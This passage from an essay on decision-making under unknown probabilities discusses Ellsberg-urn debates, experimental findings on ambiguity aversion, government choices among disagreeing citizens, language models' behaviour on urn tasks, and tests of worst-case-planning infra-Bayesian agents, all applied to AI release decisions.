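Their example of sunk costs uses the three-colour urn. Before the draw, a player can pay $3 to receive $10 if the ball is yellow. If the ball is not yellow, the player bets on red or black to win $10, whether or not they paid. Paying and then betting on black is worth $3.67 after subtracting the $3, because the ball is black or yellow two thirds of the time. Not paying and betting on red is worth $3.33. A player who sticks to plans therefore bets on black after paying and on red after not paying, although the $3 already spent can't affect which colour wins.

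Siniscalchi replies that the payment only determines which plan is best, and that the same pattern appears if improving the yellow prize costs nothing. He has some sympathy with the complaint but thinks it applies only to people who stick to plans. People who plan ahead would bet on red either way.

The deeper disagreement is about what counts as a reason to change one's preferences. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away the cigarettes, because the craving has a physical cause that thinking won't remove. They argue that a set of priors is different, because people construct it to help them think and can change it if it leads to foolish results. Siniscalchi answers that people may consider all the consequences of their preferences and still keep them, in which case a theorist who objects is only expressing a personal taste for consistency.

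This answers the charge of incoherence, but it makes criticism too difficult. Siniscalchi himself considers players irrational if they never foresee their own reversals, because they can end up with an option that is certain to be worse. The maxmin developer who can't avoid the test result does foresee the switch to Delay, and still loses 15 points under every prior. This loss is more than a matter of taste, although it isn't certain, since Delay is better if the system turns out to be dangerous.

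Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people make Ellsberg's choices because they misapply a habit that makes sense in ordinary life, where whoever offers a bet often controls the odds or knows more about them. Soares makes a similar point about a tennis match in which one player is far better, but you don't know which. If a bookmaker offers you even odds on one of them, you should suspect that she is the weaker player. Siniscalchi doubts that such habits explain the results of so many experiments, some of which try to control for them.

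Suspicion is more reasonable in AI policy than in a laboratory, because a company that asks to release a system usually knows more about it than the regulator does. A regulator who distrusts the company's figures for that reason is behaving like a good Bayesian. Some caution that looks like ambiguity aversion may therefore need no special decision rule. Soares thinks that risk aversion and loss aversion explain much of the rest, and that any ambiguity aversion people still show beyond that is a bias.

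Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that theories of ambiguity aversion have not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational, but thinks ambiguity is real. He starts from Bewley's idea that people may leave options unranked. Someone who updates every prior separately and ranks options only when all the priors agree never reverses a ranking. In Ellsberg's urn example, this person has no preference between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow", and still has none between red and black after learning that the ball isn't yellow.

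Nehring then asks how to choose between unranked options, using a version of Pascal's wager with many jealous gods. If a god exists, following the right faith gives 9, following a wrong one gives −11, and a secular life gives −10. If none exists, a secular life gives 0 and any faith gives −1. Someone with no idea which god exists may find each faith attractive for its large possible reward. Under α-maxmin with complete ignorance, each faith is better than a secular life if the weight on the worst case is below 0.9.

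But suppose there are 25 faiths and no reason to favour one. Picking a faith at random gives an average of −10.2 if one of the gods exists and −1 if none does, which is worse than a secular life in both cases. Nehring concludes that choosing a particular faith means acting on an arbitrary hope, and that a secular life is the robust choice. The same reasoning might apply to a laboratory deciding whether to rely entirely on one of 25 untested safety methods when it has no reason to prefer any of them.

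Nehring's approach also has a drawback, because which choice is robust depends on the other options available. If a government banned all the faiths but one, the argument from random choice would no longer apply. Nehring accepts this dependence, as defenders of minimax regret must. He thinks robustness is a property of the decision to endorse one option from a particular list, not of the option itself.

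### Probabilities nobody can justify

The arguments about reversals and free information concern consistency. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, object that consistency is only part of rationality. Without information, any choice of prior is arbitrary, and they think admitting this is more rational than pretending to have grounds for choosing one.

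Savage's axioms permit some unreasonable beliefs. A developer can obey all of them while giving a disaster a probability of zero for no reason, and will then never change that opinion, whatever the tests show. Another developer who says that the evidence supports any probability from 1% to 20% may break the sure-thing principle but can justify that belief much better.

Gilboa and colleagues compare the conflict between consistency and justification to a moral dilemma, where a person has to compromise between two demands. They also think that Savage's axioms are more convincing when the states of the world arise naturally than when a theorist has to construct them. "Safe" and "dangerous" are fairly natural states for a system. But if each policy might also affect the danger, a theorist may have to define a state for every possible combination of results across the policies. Three policies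 with two possible results each give eight combinations, and ten policies with four results each give more than a million. It is hard to see why a sensible person must have a probability for every one.

Bayesians can accept that an arbitrary prior is bad and still say that an arbitrary set of priors is no better. The limits of 1% and 20% need a justification as much as 10.5% does, especially the upper one if the developer uses maxmin expected utility. Even if the set is well justified, it doesn't follow that the developer should act on the worst prior in it. The need for justification is a clearer reason to be honest about the range than to be pessimistic.

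Drechsler defends ambiguity aversion only when the ambiguity is objective, that is, when it comes from the available evidence about which events are more likely and not merely from a person's feelings. On this view, a developer may reasonably treat a poorly understood system differently from a roulette wheel, but should not treat two well-understood systems differently just because one feels less familiar.

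In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede that the Bayesian method doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. They credit Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler with starting that debate. By the end of the exchange, the two sides agreed more about what Savage's theory lacks than about what should replace it.

### Governments and citizens who disagree

Justification matters more for governments than for individuals, who usually owe nobody an explanation for acting on a hunch. A government that restricts a company, or lets it expose the public to danger, does owe an explanation, and citizens who hold different probabilities may each reasonably reject the probability it used.

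Suppose half the citizens put the chance of danger at 2% and the other half at 20%, and all accept the payoffs in the running example. The table shows how far each group thinks each policy falls short of the best one.

| Policy | Shortfall for citizens who say 2% | Shortfall for citizens who say 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 136 |
| Staged | 15.4 | 20 |
| Delay | 58.4 | 0 |

A Bayesian government might average the two figures to 11% and choose Staged, but nobody in the country believes the probability is 11%. A maxmin government would choose Delay, which in effect gives the decision to the more worried half. The government could defend Staged better by telling both groups that, by their own estimates, Staged is at most 20 points worse than their best option. This is minimax regret reasoning, with citizens' opinions as the set of priors. It doesn't require citizens to agree on a probability,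 though it still depends on whose opinions count.

Consistency still matters for governments, and in some ways it is harder for them to achieve. An individual can resolve to stick to a plan, but the officials who carry out a policy may not be the ones who made it, and they may see no reason to follow their predecessors' thinking. Governments do have better means of commitment, such as laws, contracts and the time-consistent speed limits described earlier.

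Avoiding information is also much less acceptable in public life. A person may decline a medical test without explaining why, but a minister could hardly tell voters that the government had refused a free safety test because the result might change its mind. It would be better for the government to publish, before the test, what it will do after each result. In the developer's example, that would mean announcing that a test of unknown reliability will not stop a staged release. The commitment would be worth 15 points, but officials would find it very hard to keep if the system then failed.

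## How people and AI systems respond to unknown probabilities

Economists built most theories of ambiguity aversion to explain the ambiguity-averse choices associated with Ellsberg's urn. Later experiments show that these choices are less common than the theories suggest. In *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*, Oechssler and Roomets (2014) collected results from 40 experiments with such urns. The share of ambiguity-averse participants ranged from 8% to 93% and averaged 57%.

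Some of those people may not have minded the ambiguity. A player who thinks black and yellow are equally likely has no reason to prefer either to red, and may choose red just to break the tie. In experiments designed to rule this out, the average was 51%.

Oechssler and Roomets tested whether people avoid ambiguous bets because they suspect the experimenter of rigging the urn. They had students hammer nails into a board, which became the back of a machine that sent rubber balls bouncing into black or white bags. The balls determined how many blue and yellow marbles went into an urn of 30, so not even the experimenters could predict the mix. Some students knew that 9 marbles were green, which left an average of 10.5 for each of the other colours. Anyone who bet on green was accepting slightly worse odds to avoid the unknown. About 40% of students were ambiguity averse, and about 25% chose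 as if they liked ambiguity. The results were similar in a control group where someone could have rigged the urn, so suspicion is probably not the main explanation.

The usual way of paying subjects may hide some ambiguity aversion. Many experiments ask several questions and pay for one at random. If a player bets on black in one question and yellow in another, the random draw works like Raiffa's coin toss and removes the ambiguity. *Randomize at your own Risk*, by Baillon, Halevy and Li, tests this directly. It found that such payment roughly halves measured ambiguity aversion, according to *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026). But Oechssler and Roomets asked each student only one question, and most were still not averse.

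### Unlikely events and losses

An AI catastrophe would be an unlikely loss, while the classic urn experiment offers a moderate chance of a prize. Trautmann and van de Kuilen's survey of the experiments, *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015), covers both ambiguity aversion and ambiguity seeking. *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2015) predicted from the pattern in this literature that people would avoid ambiguity for moderately likely gains and unlikely losses, and seek it for unlikely gains and moderately likely losses.

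They tested this on 501 people, each of whom faced only one type of bet. Everyone received €20 and picked a colour. They then chose between a bag with a known share of winning or losing chips and a bag with an unknown mix, where the colour they had picked decided the result. With two colours the chance was 50%, and with ten it was 10%, assuming people thought every colour equally likely. A second task found the known chance that each person considered as good as the unknown one. Between 63% and 78% of people gave an answer consistent with not caring about ambiguity. The last two columns exclude these people.

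| Bet | Chose the unknown bag (everyone) | Chose the unknown bag (not neutral) | Equivalent known chance (not neutral, median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 38.9% | 15.4% | 43% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 47.9% | 64.7% | 43% |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 57.7% | 71.4% | 15% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63.0% | 28.0% | 15% |

The pattern arises because people who were not neutral toward ambiguity treated an unknown 10% chance like a known 15% chance and an unknown 50% chance like a known 43% chance, whether they stood to win or lose (last column). This made an unlikely prize look better than it should and an unlikely loss look worse.

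This could change the developer's decision. At a known 10% chance of danger, Staged is the best option. A developer who treats an unknown 10% chance as if it were 15% chooses Delay, because 15% is above the switching point of 14.3%. The same habit would lead people to overvalue a slim chance that AI will cure a disease, so it doesn't always favour caution.

However, the evidence on unlikely losses is weak. The 28% comes from only 25 people. In the full group of 73, most chose the unknown bag, including about 39 of the 48 whom Kocher and colleagues classed as neutral. Some of these 48 may have had a mild preference for ambiguity that the second task was too coarse to detect. A policy based on the majority's choices would be the opposite of one based on the choices of people with clear preferences.

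Another of their bets, with a 90% chance of winning €10 and a 10% chance of losing €10, looks more like a release decision. In this bet, 58% chose the unknown bag when asked directly, but the second task showed significant ambiguity aversion. The published version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (2018).

A 10% chance is still high compared with many estimates of AI risk. *Zooming in on Ambiguity Attitudes* (Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu, 2018) studied much rarer events with 99 students, who could win €300 or lose €300 they had just received. A bag held an unknown number of tickets marked with numbers from 1 to 200, and the students bet on one to six numbers of their choice.

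Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu checked only whether the students' answers were consistent with each other, which avoided guessing what the students believed. Suppose someone treats each of two rare events like a known 1% chance, but treats "either of them" like a 1.5% chance. If they value bets at their average payoff, they would pay €3 to insure €300 against each event separately, but only €4.50 for one policy that covers both. An insurer could therefore collect €1.50 more by selling them two policies instead of one.

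About a third of the students were close to neutral. The rest overweighted rare events in this way, and the effect was stronger for losses. A legislature that considers AI disasters one at a time might make the same mistake and spend more on preventing them than if it considered them together.

### Comparative ignorance and competence

People's attitudes to unknown odds also depend on how well informed they feel. In 1995, the psychologists Craig Fox and Amos Tversky asked some people to price both a bet with known odds and one with unknown odds, and others to price only one of the two. People who saw both bets priced the unknown one lower, but the difference nearly disappeared between the groups that saw only one. Fox and Tversky called this *comparative ignorance*, meaning that unknown odds bother people mainly when something reminds them that they could know more, or that someone else does.

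In earlier work, Chip Heath and Tversky found a *competence effect*. People who felt knowledgeable about a subject, such as football or politics, would rather bet on their own judgement than on a chance device with the same probability of winning, while people who felt ignorant preferred the chance device.

Both effects may matter for AI. Engineers who feel they understand a system may be willing to bet on it, while members of the public, who know the engineers know more, may not. The two groups could differ in caution even if they put the same probability on a disaster. A regulator who compares AI with aviation, which has good accident statistics, might also be more cautious than one who considers AI by itself.

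In *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, Chen tested whether people avoid unknown odds because someone else knows them. When Chen removed this difference in information but kept the ambiguity, subjects preferred the ambiguous bet. This conflicts with the nail board results, where about 40% of students avoided the unknown mix even though nobody knew it. How much other people's knowledge matters therefore seems to depend on the design of the experiment.

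Some of the variation in how people respond to ambiguity comes from differences between individuals. *Ambiguity Attitudes about Investments* surveyed a representative sample of investors about a familiar company's shares, a local and a foreign stock index, and a cryptocurrency. It separately measured how ambiguous each investment seemed to investors and how much they disliked ambiguity. Investors who were averse to ambiguity about one asset tended to be averse to it about the others.

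### A test of whole theories

Most of these experiments test for one pattern of choices. Dembo and colleagues instead test complete theories on many choices by the same person, using data that Ahn, Choi, Gale and Kariv published in 2014. In each of 50 rounds, 154 subjects divided a budget among three accounts, only one of which would pay out. One account had a known one-in-three chance of paying. The other two shared the remaining two-thirds chance in an unknown proportion, like black and yellow in Ellsberg's urn. Prices changed from round to round, and subjects could avoid all ambiguity by holding equal amounts in the two unknown accounts.

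A subject shows Ellsberg's pattern in this design if they buy more of the known account than of a cheaper unknown one, whichever unknown account is the cheap one. As with the urn, no single set of probabilities fits both choices.

Earlier studies usually assumed a formula for utility and estimated its parameters, so a wrong formula or careless choices could be mistaken for ambiguity aversion. Dembo and colleagues avoid this problem by looking for contradictions between a person's choices. Suppose someone buys portfolio A when B would have cost 5% less, and in another round buys B when A would have cost 5% less. No utility function that favours more money fits both choices. The contradiction disappears if one ignores alternatives that cost 95% of the budget or more, so this person scores 0.95, where 1 is perfect consistency.

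They then calculate how well each person's choices fit stricter theories, again without assuming a formula for the utility of money. The table shows how many subjects reach a given score.

| Theory | Above 0.85 | Above 0.9 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with equal probabilities | 53.9% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Any sensible theory with equal probabilities | 66.2% | 44.8% | 22.1% |
| α-maxmin | 70.8% | 39.6% | 15.6% |
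| Any sensible theory that allows several priors | 83.1% | 68.2% | 38.3% |

"Sensible" here means that a person never prefers a portfolio that is plainly worse given the known odds. The second row allows people to respond to risk in ways that expected utility forbids, as long as they treat all three accounts as equally likely. The last row gives the most that any of the usual ambiguity models could achieve, including smooth ambiguity, which Dembo and colleagues could not test separately.

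Expected utility did about as well here as in a matching experiment in which 168 people knew all the odds, so unknown probabilities did not make people noticeably less consistent. But they did give other theories more scope to improve on expected utility, because a model with several priors can explain many of the departures from it. Simulated subjects who made random errors showed less of this pattern, so the better fit in the last row isn't due only to the model's flexibility.

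No single theory fitted everyone. α-maxmin fitted 43% of subjects better than the theories with equal probabilities did, and 45% of them worse. The best-fitting weight on the worst case was usually just above one half, and it was below 0.65 for nearly everyone. Weights near 1, which mean judging each portfolio almost entirely by the worst possible split of the two thirds, fitted very badly.

This doesn't rule out maxmin expected utility with a narrower range, because here too the range and the weight can't be inferred separately from choices. A weight of 0.55 on the worst split leads to the same choices as pure maxmin by someone who thinks each unknown account has between a 30% and 36.7% chance of paying.

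In the developer's problem, α-maxmin selects Staged for any weight between about 0.16 and 0.70. A developer with the same aversion to ambiguity as almost any subject in this experiment would therefore choose a staged release. But the subjects were betting on small prizes with fairly high chances of winning, and they might be much more cautious about a possible catastrophe.

### From urns to public policy

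The economists Loïc Berger and Valentina Bosetti tested policymakers' attitudes to unknown probabilities at the 2015 Paris climate conference and found that they were generally ambiguity averse. This suggests that expertise in public affairs doesn't remove the aversion, but it doesn't show that policymakers negotiate climate treaties by a worst-case rule. Trautmann and van de Kuilen found only limited and mixed evidence on whether attitudes in experiments correlate with decisions elsewhere.

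None of these experiments involved decisions about AI. They can still help a government predict how citizens will react, for example, to an announcement that a system has "an unknown chance" of causing harm. They can also help officials recognize their own habits, such as giving too much weight to a risk because it is listed separately.

It is less clear whether a government should share its citizens' aversion to ambiguity. If most citizens dislike ambiguous risks even after thinking carefully, their government has some reason to avoid such risks, just as a pension fund should respect its members' dislike of risk. But the experiments mostly record quick choices about small sums, so they don't show whether people would keep this aversion after seeing that an insurer could exploit it, or whether someone who bets cautiously with their own €20 wants the state to be equally cautious about a technology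 that might save other people's lives.

### Language models and the urn

Companies increasingly use AI systems to give advice and make decisions, so how these systems respond to ambiguity matters too. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave several language models a version of Ellsberg's problem. One urn holds 25 red and 25 black balls, and another holds 50 balls in an unspecified mix. The model chooses an urn and wins a stated sum, such as $30, if it draws a red ball.

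Most of the models chose the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. This was surprising because the models that reasoned before answering stayed close to maximising the average payoff in their other choices. One model mostly followed the order in which the options appeared, which made it seem neutral.

The task probably exaggerates the aversion because the sample prompt doesn't allow the model to answer that the urns are equally good. A model that rates them equally but always breaks ties in favour of known odds will choose the known urn every time, even though a tiny improvement in the other would make it switch. Many experiments on people have the same problem, but people don't all break ties in the same way. Putting only 24 red balls in the known urn, much as Oechssler and Roomets did with their green marbles, would show whether a model would accept worse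 odds to avoid ambiguity.

Because only red wins, a model might also suspect a trick, as it may have learned to do from stories and textbooks. Letting it choose the winning colour would reduce that worry. Most of the models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

The models' attitudes were also easy to change. When Tak and colleagues prompted one of them to act sad, it became slightly more averse to the unknown urn. When they instead shifted its internal activity in a direction associated with sadness, it became less averse, as sad people do in some experiments. A developer who asks a language model whether to release a system should therefore check whether the advice stays the same when the question is reworded, and should not treat it as independent evidence for caution.

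### Agents that plan for the worst case

The infra-Bayesian agents described earlier are cautious by design, because they assume the worst about whatever their designers can't assign probabilities to. They also learn in an unusual way, because when an observation rules out some possibilities, they record what they would have earned in them and add this to their later calculations.

This prevents the reversal that affects an ordinary maxmin player in Ellsberg's urn. Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent plans to bet on "black or yellow" and learns that the ball is not yellow. If the urn holds *k* black balls, the agent values the two remaining bets, before rescaling, at

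black: *k*/90 + (60 − *k*)/90 = 2/3,

red: 30/90 + (60 − *k*)/90 = (90 − *k*)/90.

The second term in each is what the agent would have won on yellow. The lowest value of red is 1/3, when *k* is 60, so the agent sticks to black. The drawback, which Siniscalchi objected to, is that a prize the agent can no longer win affects its choice.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tests infra-Bayesian agents on simple gambling machines. In one test, the first machine pays out with a chance between 30% and 70% and the second with a chance between 40% and 80%. The chances can change every round, and an opponent might be setting them. The agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per round. It does so even if the first machine keeps paying more, because an opponent could be luring it into switching.

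The paper compares this agent with Bayesians who are each certain of one extreme pair of chances, and some of these Bayesians choose the first machine. But a Bayesian who considered every allowed pair equally likely would choose the second machine, as this agent does. The test therefore shows the danger of a badly chosen prior more than an advantage of planning for the worst.

Another test is closer to the developer's problem. One machine pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, but the agent has to find out which is which. In a risky world, the better machine also has a small chance of taking away 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while each Bayesian agent starts with a fixed one. The table shows regret relative to an agent that knows everything about its world.

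| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When nearly every world is risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a terrible prior. When nearly every world is safe, it gives up almost all the extra winnings from the better machine. The Bayesian's rare catastrophes don't offset this difference. Even if the Bayesian lost 1,000 points in each catastrophe, its average loss would be 15 points per run, less than the 39.6-point difference in winnings.

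The paper doesn't test a Bayesian with a more moderate prior, such as 20%, so it can't show whether worst-case planning is better than avoiding overconfidence. All the agents also know from the start that the better machine might be a trap. Neither method would protect an agent from a danger that its designers had left out.
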